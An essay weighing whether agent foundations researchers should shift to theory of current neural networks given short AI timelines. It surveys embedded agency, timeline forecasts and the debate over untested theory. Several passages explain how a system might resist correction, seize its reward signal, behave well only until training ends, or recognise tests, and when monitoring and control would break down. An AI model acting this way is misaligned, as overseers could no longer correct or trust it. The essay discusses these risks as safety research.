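# Redirecting Agent Theory Toward Current AI Systems Under Short Timelines

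## Agent foundations, current AI systems and short timelines

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a general mathematical theory of goal-pursuing minds, whatever they are made of. Much of it developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before anyone knew which kind of AI would dominate. Neural networks now do, and some forecasters expect AI to overtake the best human researchers within a year or two. Several theorists have therefore turned to the mathematics of the networks that companies train today, hoping for results in time to be useful. Others think the older questions still need answers and doubt that studying one generation of machines will answer them.

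The most ambitious part of agent foundations is its aim for a theory that applies to minds "whatever those minds consist of". The essay *Agent foundations* compares the field with computer science, where the theory of computation holds on any hardware. A good theory of agents would likewise cover a language model, a person and a machine nobody has designed yet. The field also has a practical motive. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, and Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, describes agent foundations as an attempt to give AI developers the same ability.

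### The four groups of questions

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the standard overview of the subject, begins with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent. She lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can alter herself or be altered by things around her.

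Marcus Hutter's AIXI provides a theory of Alexei. It is a formula for an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. The agent weights each environment by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the environment's program in bits, drops the environments that do not fit what it has observed, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy as well as they understand Alexei, and they sort what is missing from that understanding into four overlapping groups.

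In decision theory, an embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, so it is unclear what "the result of choosing otherwise" means. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own source code and cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof of one where x is larger than y, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

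The reason is a sentence P, "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0." If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent did not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P (formally, □(□P → P) → □P). A proof of P therefore exists, the agent finds it, and more thinking never corrects the mistake. Related puzzles arise when the world contains a copy of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs must each decide whether to cooperate, and theorists disagree about whether each should reason as if it chose for both.

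The second group concerns world models small enough to fit inside an agent that is itself part of the world. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Many of its guarantees hold only if the true world is on the list, which an agent smaller than its world cannot ensure. Sometimes no accurate model is possible. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person mapping the route of an unfinished road, whose builders will look at the map and then deliberately build a different route.

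Agent foundations also studies uncertainty about logical facts. A person can know how to compute the digits of pi without knowing whether the digit in position 10^100 is odd. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. This is hard to fix. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a rich enough mathematical theory, and if an agent starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on each new proof, its beliefs end up swinging back and forth. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a partial answer. Roughly, it requires only that no quickly computable series of bets can exploit the agent's beliefs.

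Robust delegation is the problem of handing one's goals to something more capable, which may be a successor, a tool or one's own future self. It has several parts, and each has a homely example:

- Trust in successors: a driver going to a new city plans the route but not every step, and relies on a later self to fill in the rest. In formal models, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own proofs run into Löb's theorem again and become inconsistent. Agents that extend the trust without a reason can put a task off forever.
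- Value specification: a basketball coach who picks players by height alone will find the team less good than the general link between height and skill suggested. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. In a harsher case, a machine that learns its goal from a reward button does best by seizing the button.
- Corrigibility: a machine built to win at chess will win fewer games if its owner rewrites it to play draughts, so it has a reason to resist the rewriting. Theorists want a design that accepts such correction anyway.

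The last group, subsystem alignment, is about conflict inside a single agent. A program for building houses might create a sub-program whose only goal is to build stairs, and end up with too many stairs. Conflict that arises by accident is a harder problem. Any powerful search through a rich space of programs may find one that has its own goal, and the search will keep that program as long as its behaviour scores well. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception. A program found this way might even behave well only until training ends.

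Demski and Garrabrant also show that testing can settle little in the worst case. Suppose a program of length L should print only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and the tester cannot read the code. To be certain that the program will never print a 0, the tester must wait as long as the slowest 0-printing program of that length takes to print its first 0. This time grows faster than any computable function of L. A trained network is not an arbitrary program, though, and much of the theory that people now propose in place of agent foundations is meant to exploit the difference.

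### How current models are made

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, many billions of them in today's leading systems. To train one, a developer chooses an architecture (the form of the formula), a set of data, a loss that measures how badly the network does on the data, and a rule for updating the weights (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*). The basic rule is gradient descent, θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model. They first pre-train it on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and gives it a broad store of patterns.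 They then fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or answers that a program can check. Finally, they turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools and to "scaffolding", software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

Programmers never specify what the system will do in a new situation. Researchers can record every weight and every update, so Simon and colleagues see complexity, rather than opacity, as the obstacle to understanding the process. They concede that developers found most of their methods by trial and error. Researchers can still use scaling laws to predict a network's loss from its size, data and computing budget across many orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average, so it doesn't show how the network will respond to one unusual request. Two networks can fit the training data equally well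 and behave differently on other inputs.

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), existing theory often fails to specify in advance when a model will generalise well to inputs unlike its training data. The paper also points to adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network err, which are easy to construct but hard to characterise or prevent. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less useful than it was. A model would need this ability to behave well only until training ends, but it would also need a goal it is waiting to pursue. Being able to recognise a test does not imply that a model has such a goal.

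### Theory of current systems and near-term results

Theory of current systems is mathematical work on neural networks as developers train them today, or on training methods that developers could apply to them. The "learning mechanics" that Simon and colleagues advocate is a clear example. They study networks simple enough to solve exactly, or limits such as infinite width. From these they derive numerical predictions about training, which they test by experiment. Like physicists, they care more about predicting average behaviour accurately than about guarantees for the worst case. Safety researchers may want those guarantees, so not all of this work will transfer to safety.

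Theory about current networks differs from purely empirical safety work in using mathematical arguments to draw conclusions beyond the cases tested. The difference can look small because both study the same networks. Suppose a team sends a model ten thousand requests and counts the harmful replies. This empirical result supports conclusions about requests similar to those in the sample. A theorist would instead derive the rate of harmful replies from the model's weights, under stated assumptions, in a way that also covers requests too rare to appear in the sample. Good theory of this kind still needs experiments to test it.

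A near-term result is a theoretical result that could change how people train, test or judge an AI system within about three years. For example, theory about wide networks helped developers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a large one, which avoids many expensive experiments. This engineering example has no direct bearing on safety, but it shows that theory can change how systems are trained. A lot of theory about current systems never affects practice, and a theorem about agents in general could in principle be near-term. Agent foundations has mostly not aimed for near-term results. Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science rather than engineering, and say they are usually not trying to connect each puzzle to a particular failure of a particular machine. Theory of current systems is most useful if the AI that matters resembles today's,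 a possibility Paul Christiano considered in a 2016 essay on "prosaic" alignment.

### Timelines in late 2026

Whether three years is a long time depends on when very capable AI arrives. People with short timelines think AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably come within a few years. Until recently, this was far from the usual expert view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047.

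On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given only a 50% chance of reaching the research milestone before 2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028.

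Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4%. When they keep only the model runs that match this speed-up, the median date for the research milestone is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations run from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The February 2027 date relies heavily on one estimate of one company, though most of the simpler extrapolations point to 2027 even without further speed-up from automation.

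OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets a target in the same range, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company reports that it already has a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.

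Tadepalli (2026) expects slower progress and raises several objections to the November forecast in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured progress in automating AI research, which is weak evidence about whether such automation quickly leads to AI that beats experts at everything, because data from other fields may be the bottleneck. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may also come from extra computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, one model implies a 1.24-fold speed-up with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli also finds the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff, up to twelvefold, implausible, since even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers to a question about such trade-offs imply a gain closer to 1.3-fold.

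The objection about other fields does not affect the research milestone, which is what "short timelines" means here. The other two objections do, but the figure of 1.3 probably understates the total effect of AI, because OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the newest models with an older one rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true gain to be higher than the survey implies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes an intermediate view. He considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and warns against plans that fail if the decisive events come later. Recent experience favours forecasts of faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and professional-grade forecasters had underestimated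 it even more, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. This record is short, and it covers AI capabilities that are easier to score than the replacement of a research staff.

Gillen, who is starting a new agent foundations team with Demski, Garrabrant and two others, accepts that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Gillen thinks the same is true of most AI safety work.

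## The argument from short timelines, premise by premise

Theorists were hearing calls to change direction well before the forecasts of late 2026. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that many alignment researchers do blue-sky theory with little connection to real machine-learning models, and warns of a lot of trouble if timelines are short. Written out in full, the argument behind such complaints has five premises:

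1. AI will soon supersede the work of human theorists.
2. Agent foundations needs longer than that to produce anything usable.
3. Unfinished theory is worth little.
4. The same theorists could do useful work on current AI systems.
5. That work would lower the risk from AI more, for each year spent, than agent foundations would.

If all five premises hold, theorists should shift their work to current AI systems. Most of them are matters of degree, so an objection can weaken the argument without defeating it.

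### How soon AI will supersede human theorists

Others besides the AI Futures Project expect very capable AI soon. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on theory about neural networks, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and the more sceptical Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that is right, a ten-year project that starts now will more likely than not finish first.

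In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, gives Ord's own view that transformative AI is likely a decade away. According to the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Ord accepts that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. But Ord rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two, and would rather see people specialise so that the field as a whole covers many dates. This is a good argument against having every theorist switch to current systems, but it leaves open how many should.

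AI research also differs from the theory of agents. The forecasts for 2027 concern the work of an AI company, where researchers can test most ideas by training something. Agent foundations depends more on finding the right definitions. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks a lot depends on whether progress mostly needs hill climbing (a long series of small improvements) or rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence out of networks of simple units. Ord thinks current models may manage the hill climbing but have not yet shown that they can produce the rare ideas. If a theory of agents needs ideas of that sort, human theorists could stay useful for a while after AI has taken over the engineering.

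Short timelines threaten theorists' work even if no AI ever learns to do it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord is interested in the point where AI changes civilisation, for example because it could take over from humanity if misaligned, or because it has doubled the speed of technological progress. Such changes would probably disrupt plans that only produce results afterwards. A theorem that arrives after a company has trained and released a dangerous system can't change how the company trained it.

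A deliberate slowdown would relax the deadline and make long projects worth more. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A theorist could wait for the pause before starting a long project, but the project would go slowly if nobody had kept up with the problems in the meantime. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues more generally that people can't put off all long-timeline work without losing something.

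### How long agent foundations needs

Nobody can say with confidence how long a general theory of agents will take. Gillen's new team is working on the nature of concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory, none of which has an obvious end point. Even Vladimir_Nesov (2025), who defends the field in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, gives agent foundations as an example of research that could be decades from practical use if only humans work on it.

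This seems about right. Theorists have produced pieces of a theory, such as logical induction, but have not joined them together. Much of the work is also serial. A result about trust between agents may first require a better account of what an agent is, so doubling the number of theorists does not halve the time.

AI might do decades of theory in months, which would make the second premise false. Gillen's team joined Resolution, an organisation focused on automating alignment research, partly to try this. Gillen is not sure how much it will help, and before joining he worried that research on automation might improve AI capabilities in general and so shorten the time left.

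Speeding up theory only helps if theory gains on AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that a usable theory is twenty years away at today's pace and dangerous AI is four years away. If AI triples the speed of both, the theory takes almost seven years and dangerous AI arrives in sixteen months. To arrive first, theory has to speed up more than five times as much as AI development does. It might well speed up less, because research is easier to automate when a computer can check the results. Christiano thinks AI's conceptual research may for some time be poor and optimised to look good in the short run.

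Theorists would also need access to the best models. Lucas Teixeira, in the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, expects AI companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI can do that research. johnswentworth replies that at least five companies have plenty of computing power and that theorists need only one of them to sell access. Thane Ruthenis doubts that public access will last. Companies might stop selling models that are extremely useful for cyberattacks, and if progress accelerates, being ninety days behind could mean using a much weaker model. AI help is therefore a reason to doubt the second premise, but a much stronger one for theorists who work closely with a leading company.

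### What unfinished theory is worth

Vladimir_Nesov accepts that time may run out but argues that unfinished theory would still have value. Once AI systems can do alignment research, people will have to decide what the systems should work on. They can choose any line of research that someone has already set out, however incomplete, and the better they understand it, the better they can direct the AI. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. The months or years before AI takes over research would then be a good time to clear up confusions in decision theory, even if timelines were certain to be short. The argument assumes that someone will pick up the work. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, warns that AI agents will probably never pursue a research direction that their company's leaders don't respect,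 so theorists who plan to hand over their work should put a lot of effort into credibility.

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replies to Vladimir_Nesov that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. A half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but every hour spent on it is an hour not spent on testing existing models, interpretability, monitoring or governance. The paper could even do harm if its ideas are wrong and the AI builds on them. Charbel-Raphaël also suspects motivated reasoning, since theorists look for reasons why their work still matters. The factor of ten is a guess. The objection about time is serious, but it depends on the other work being better, which is the fifth premise. The danger of entrenching bad ideas counts against handing over unfinished theory. The possibility of motivated reasoning is a good reason to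 check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Both sides could agree on which parts of a theory to write down first. Charbel-Raphaël would rather give future AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. A commenter who broadly accepts the hand-over idea says the most important things to produce are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. A theorist with two years left might therefore do better to state exactly what a solution to corrigibility must satisfy than to develop one candidate solution a little further. This would also help with another worry in the thread, that the AI doing the research may be untrustworthy, because people can use an untrusted system more safely if they know how to check its answers.

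Unfinished theory can also be useful without any hand-over. Gillen counts *Risks from Learned Optimization* among the products of the agent foundations tradition. The paper described the problem of a trained system having its own goal, and safety researchers now look for this problem in real models, although nobody has a complete theory of agents. But we can't infer from one influential example how often an abandoned project leaves something useful behind.

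### An illustrative comparison

A made-up example shows how much the value of unfinished work matters. Suppose a two-year project on current systems and a ten-year project in agent foundations would each be worth one unit per year of work if finished in time. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that human work still matters after two years and a 5% chance that it still matters after ten. If unfinished work is worth nothing, the expected value per year of work is 0.40 for the short project and 0.05 for the long one, a ratio of 8 to 1.

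Now suppose that unfinished work keeps 20% of its value. If p is the chance of finishing in time and s is the share of value that unfinished work keeps, the expected value is p + (1 − p)s. The short project is worth 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.52 and the long one 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24, so the short project's advantage falls to about 2.2 to 1.

The table adds two other cases. In the first, unfinished work keeps only 5% of its value, which cuts the long project's value to about a tenth of what it would be with no deadline. This is one way to read Charbel-Raphaël's estimate. The second uses chances of 80% and 50%, roughly what Erdil's forecasts suggest.

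| Chance that human work still matters after 2 and 10 years | Share of value kept by unfinished work | Short project | Long project | Advantage of short project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 5% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 to 1 |
| 40% and 5% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.10 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 40% and 5% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 80% and 50% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 80% and 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.4 to 1 |

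The short project scores higher in every row, but only because the example gives both projects the same value when they succeed. In the 2.2 to 1 case, the long project would score higher, 0.72 to 0.52, if a finished theory of agents were worth three times as much per year of work. But the example also favors the long project in one respect. If AI overtakes theorists after eighteen months, a two-year project will be mostly done and a ten-year project will have barely started, so the long project will probably keep a smaller share of its value.

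### Whether theorists can help with current systems

A weak form of the fourth premise is easy to accept. Mathematicians have plenty to study in neural networks, and Vladimir_Nesov grants that interpretability of language models and AI control (methods for using an AI safely even if it is misaligned) are more plausibly useful in the short term than decision theory. Ideas about existing systems are also easier to test.

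It is less clear that agent foundations researchers would be good at this. Someone who has spent ten years on logic and decision theory may be a mediocre machine-learning researcher, and would then be competing with many people who have better training. A theorist who switches out of duty could also lose their curiosity. Gillen thinks that without curiosity it is easy to slip away from the deep confusions that the field needs to resolve, and wants the new team to stay curious.

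But theorists can work on current systems without running experiments. ARC needs people who can estimate what a complicated computation will do by reasoning about its structure, which is closer to mathematics than to software engineering. A logician might move there fairly easily. So the premise probably holds for a good share of theorists, though not all, and those who switch will need some time to become useful. If they need a year to retrain, a two-year project takes three, which is a serious delay when time is short.

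### Which work lowers the risk more

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* argues that people should favour work aimed at short timelines, and it gives two general reasons to work on current systems. Research aimed at longer timelines is less neglected, and it has to speculate about how developers will build AI in a situation that may look quite different from today's. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* doubts that short-timeline work is better in general, but agrees that short timelines favour detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use. The point about speculation applies less to agent foundations than to most long-term research, because the field tries to avoid assumptions about how anyone will build AI.

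However, some work on current systems may do nothing about the worst risks. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises both blue-sky theory and techniques that might work now but will predictably fail for superhuman systems. David Manheim agrees with Vladimir_Nesov and adds that making the first human-level systems safe does not necessarily solve the problem for superintelligence, which could come much later.

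Christiano has made the most detailed recent case for ambitious theory despite short timelines. When he returned to lead ARC in 2026, he put the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30%. By "break down" he means that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. Existing methods could all fail at about the same time:

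- Researchers try to shape how models generalise by adjusting the training process. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, and then none of these adjustments would work.
- Developers monitor models and restrict what they can do. This stops working once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out, and nobody knows when that will happen.
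- Better tests and interpretability can reveal that a model is misaligned. The developer may still have no good way to fix it.

If the methods do fail, the world will need a new approach and will have little time to find one. Christiano thinks efforts to delay uncontrollable AI would probably gain months or years, not decades, and that a delay of even four years is less likely than not. During that time people would be busy with emergencies, and AI might not yet be good enough to take over conceptual research. He therefore wants some researchers to do this research in advance, though he gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

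The same estimate implies a 70 to 80% chance that existing methods could work in principle. Even then, Christiano thinks AI could take over because developers apply the methods badly, and he regards this as one of the main arguments against working on a project like his own. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. His argument therefore supports a small group of ambitious theorists. Some critics would support a larger group because they think his 20 to 30% is too low. They argue that developers have not aligned today's models, so there are few working methods to scale up.

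By November 2026 Christiano sounded more urgent. Patel reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution during the intelligence explosion. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, which covers all existing methods together. The view gives some support to preparing theory for AI to finish. But a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year also leaves ARC and everyone else less time to prepare. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

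Christiano wants ambitious theory about neural networks, so none of this defends agent foundations. The theory would explain how a trained network produces its behaviour, and developers could use those explanations to predict how it will generalise and then to train it better. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be no larger than those of the past ten years, so he thinks theory about networks will still apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that, apart from its timing, Christiano's picture of the danger is remarkably close to what he might have described in 2016.

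Defenders of agent foundations can argue, as Christiano does, that existing methods may fail and that somebody should prepare a replacement. But they also have to show that a general theory of agents would lead to a method that developers could use within the months or years that a delay might gain. Christiano's programme at least starts from the networks that developers would need to fix, whereas agent foundations researchers would first have to produce the theory and then connect it to those networks.

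Gillen expects little from most safety work if superintelligence comes soon, and generally prioritizes efforts to delay or stop the AI race over technical research. He defends the field but doesn't claim that it could succeed in time. Mowshowitz is similarly pessimistic and has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

This pessimism changes the comparison in the fifth premise. If neither kind of theory helps much when AI arrives soon, the choice between them depends mainly on what happens if it arrives later, when a ten-year project would have time to finish. Short timelines would then be a reason to campaign for a pause, but only a weak reason to switch theories. Someone who thinks work on current systems has even a modest chance of preventing a disaster in the next two or three years should reject this conclusion, because agent foundations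 has almost no chance of doing so.

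## Whether theory of agents needs tests on existing systems

Some critics would want agent foundations to change even if powerful AI were fifty years away. They complain that the field makes no predictions about anything that exists. If theorists never compare their ideas with a real system, they may not find out that the ideas are wrong, however much time they have.

### The exchange over Altair's essay

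In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), agent foundations researcher Alex Altair tries to explain why he runs no experiments. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He describes the field as neither quite science nor quite mathematics. He wants to understand agency, a real phenomenon, but he works almost entirely by trying to state and prove theorems, and he isn't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

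Altair points out that powerful agents don't exist, and that building one to study it would be too dangerous. He thinks current AI models don't display the phenomenon he cares about, and that theorists already have enough information. Nobody could have worked out chemistry from everyday experience, but theorists have spent decades living among agents, and they know the basic laws of computation. They still have to work out what follows from those laws, such as what fraction of AI systems would seek power or resources as a means to other goals. There are precedents for developing theory first. People designed programming languages that could express any computation before anyone had built a computer that could run them, and they developed much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers.

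The longest comment on *Agent foundations* comes from an anonymous critic who does not work in AI safety. The critic argues that elegant models are mostly wrong. For every simple model that predicts a complicated system well, a huge number of similar-looking ones miss something essential, and we can only tell them apart by observation. The critic also considers stories about pure mathematics that later proved useful misleading, because nobody tells stories about the mathematics that didn't, and suggests that computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal definition.

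The critic argues that theorists already have systems to test their theories on. Humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can run cheap experiments on a language model. How closely either resembles an agent is an empirical question that a theory of agency should answer. If a theory has no implications for humans or current models, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which may, like them, have no distinct goal that the rest of the system serves.

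Another commenter, aysja, replies that many of the most important ideas in science came from thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Landauer's limit, Turing machines, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. Aysja adds that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that counting failures ignores how much the successes were worth. The critic answers that these ideas succeeded only because scientists then checked them, repaired them and threw out their rivals. The two positions are compatible, because thinking may be a good way to find theories even if it can't reliably show whether they are true.

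Altair's replies narrow the disagreement. By "experiments" he means work such as running PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, not all contact with reality. He constantly worries whether his assumptions match the world, and he will look for ways to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. Nate Showell compares the field to string theory, whose subject matter experiments can't reach. Altair answers that he is trying to find out "what the heck is up with agency at all" and wants testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

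This is hard to reconcile with his view that experiments on current models would not be useful. If agency is as general as the field assumes, existing systems are examples of it, even if poor ones. A theory that covered only very powerful agents could not be tested until such agents existed, but it would not be a theory of agents in general, and it might not cover the first powerful AI systems.

Showell asks for predictions. Cole Wyeth offers one, which is that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences from the "universal distribution" without extra training. This distribution favours short programs, much as AIXI does. An experiment apparently confirmed the prediction, though Wyeth calls the connection to theory very loose.

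### Three separate demands

Critics of untested theory may be asking for any of three things:

- that theorists test their theory now;
- that somebody could test it in principle;
- that its concepts come from systems that people have observed.

A theory can meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, a theory whose concepts all come from language models could still have no testable consequences. Altair accepts that his eventual theory should be testable and rejects only the demand for tests now. He thinks long experience of agents has already given him enough to find the right concepts.

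Altair's main precedent is Turing's theory of computation, published in 1936. He says Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubt this. As dsj remembers Andrew Hodges's biography, Turing devised the theory to settle a problem posed by the mathematician David Hilbert, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every question of formal logic. Altair concedes that he isn't confident. If the commenters are right, the theory's practical value was a by-product, which makes it a weaker precedent for people trying to solve a practical problem by pure thought.

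Turing's proofs needed no experiments, because the conclusions follow from his definition of a computing machine. However, a single counterexample would have refuted his claim that the definition covers every mechanical procedure. He based the definition on something he could observe, a person calculating with pencil and paper. Agent foundations researchers can observe many agents, but they have not yet agreed on a definition that works as well as Turing's.

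In 1961 Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This limit was testable in principle from the start, but according to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014), nobody tested it for over fifty years because the heat involved is only about 10^(−21) joules. Meanwhile, theorists used the principle to explain why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that extracts work from a gas by keeping track of its molecules, cannot break the second law of thermodynamics. The demon must eventually clear its memory, which takes work. The argument persuaded most physicists, but some remained sceptical.

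A group in Lyon ran the first test in 2012. They used a microscopic particle in a trap with two wells, one for each value of a bit. In a later account, *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto report that the average heat approached Landauer's limit as they erased the bit more slowly. Their early trap could not erase the bit completely, so they had to correct for the difference. Jun and colleagues solved this problem by controlling the particle with a camera and electric fields. They lowered the barrier between the wells, tilted the trap towards one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt, so the particle ended up in the same well wherever it had started. Extrapolated to very slow erasure, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, against a predicted 0.69 kT. When they left out the tilt and so erased nothing, the work was 0.05 kT, close to the predicted zero.

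So an untested theory can be useful for decades. But physicists had good reason to believe Landauer's result before anyone measured it, because he was extending thermodynamics, which they had already tested thoroughly. Agent foundations can borrow from probability theory and game theory, but has no comparable body of confirmed laws about agents.

### Belief states in neural networks

A better example for agent foundations comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It describes what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used the theory to make a prediction about transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

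Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new pattern. The next bit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has a 75% chance of being 1. A good predictor therefore has to remember more than its forecast of the next bit, which is the same in both cases.

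It has to track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state of the source given everything seen so far. The current belief is a row of probabilities η, and T(x) is the table of probabilities that the source moves from one hidden state to another while emitting the symbol x. After seeing x, the new belief is η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

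If the source has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain the same fractal in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input. The theory made this plausible but didn't guarantee it. One researcher has built a transformer by hand that solves a similar task perfectly without arranging its activations like this.

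The team trained a small transformer on Mess3, recorded 64 activations at its last layer for each input, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the team fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

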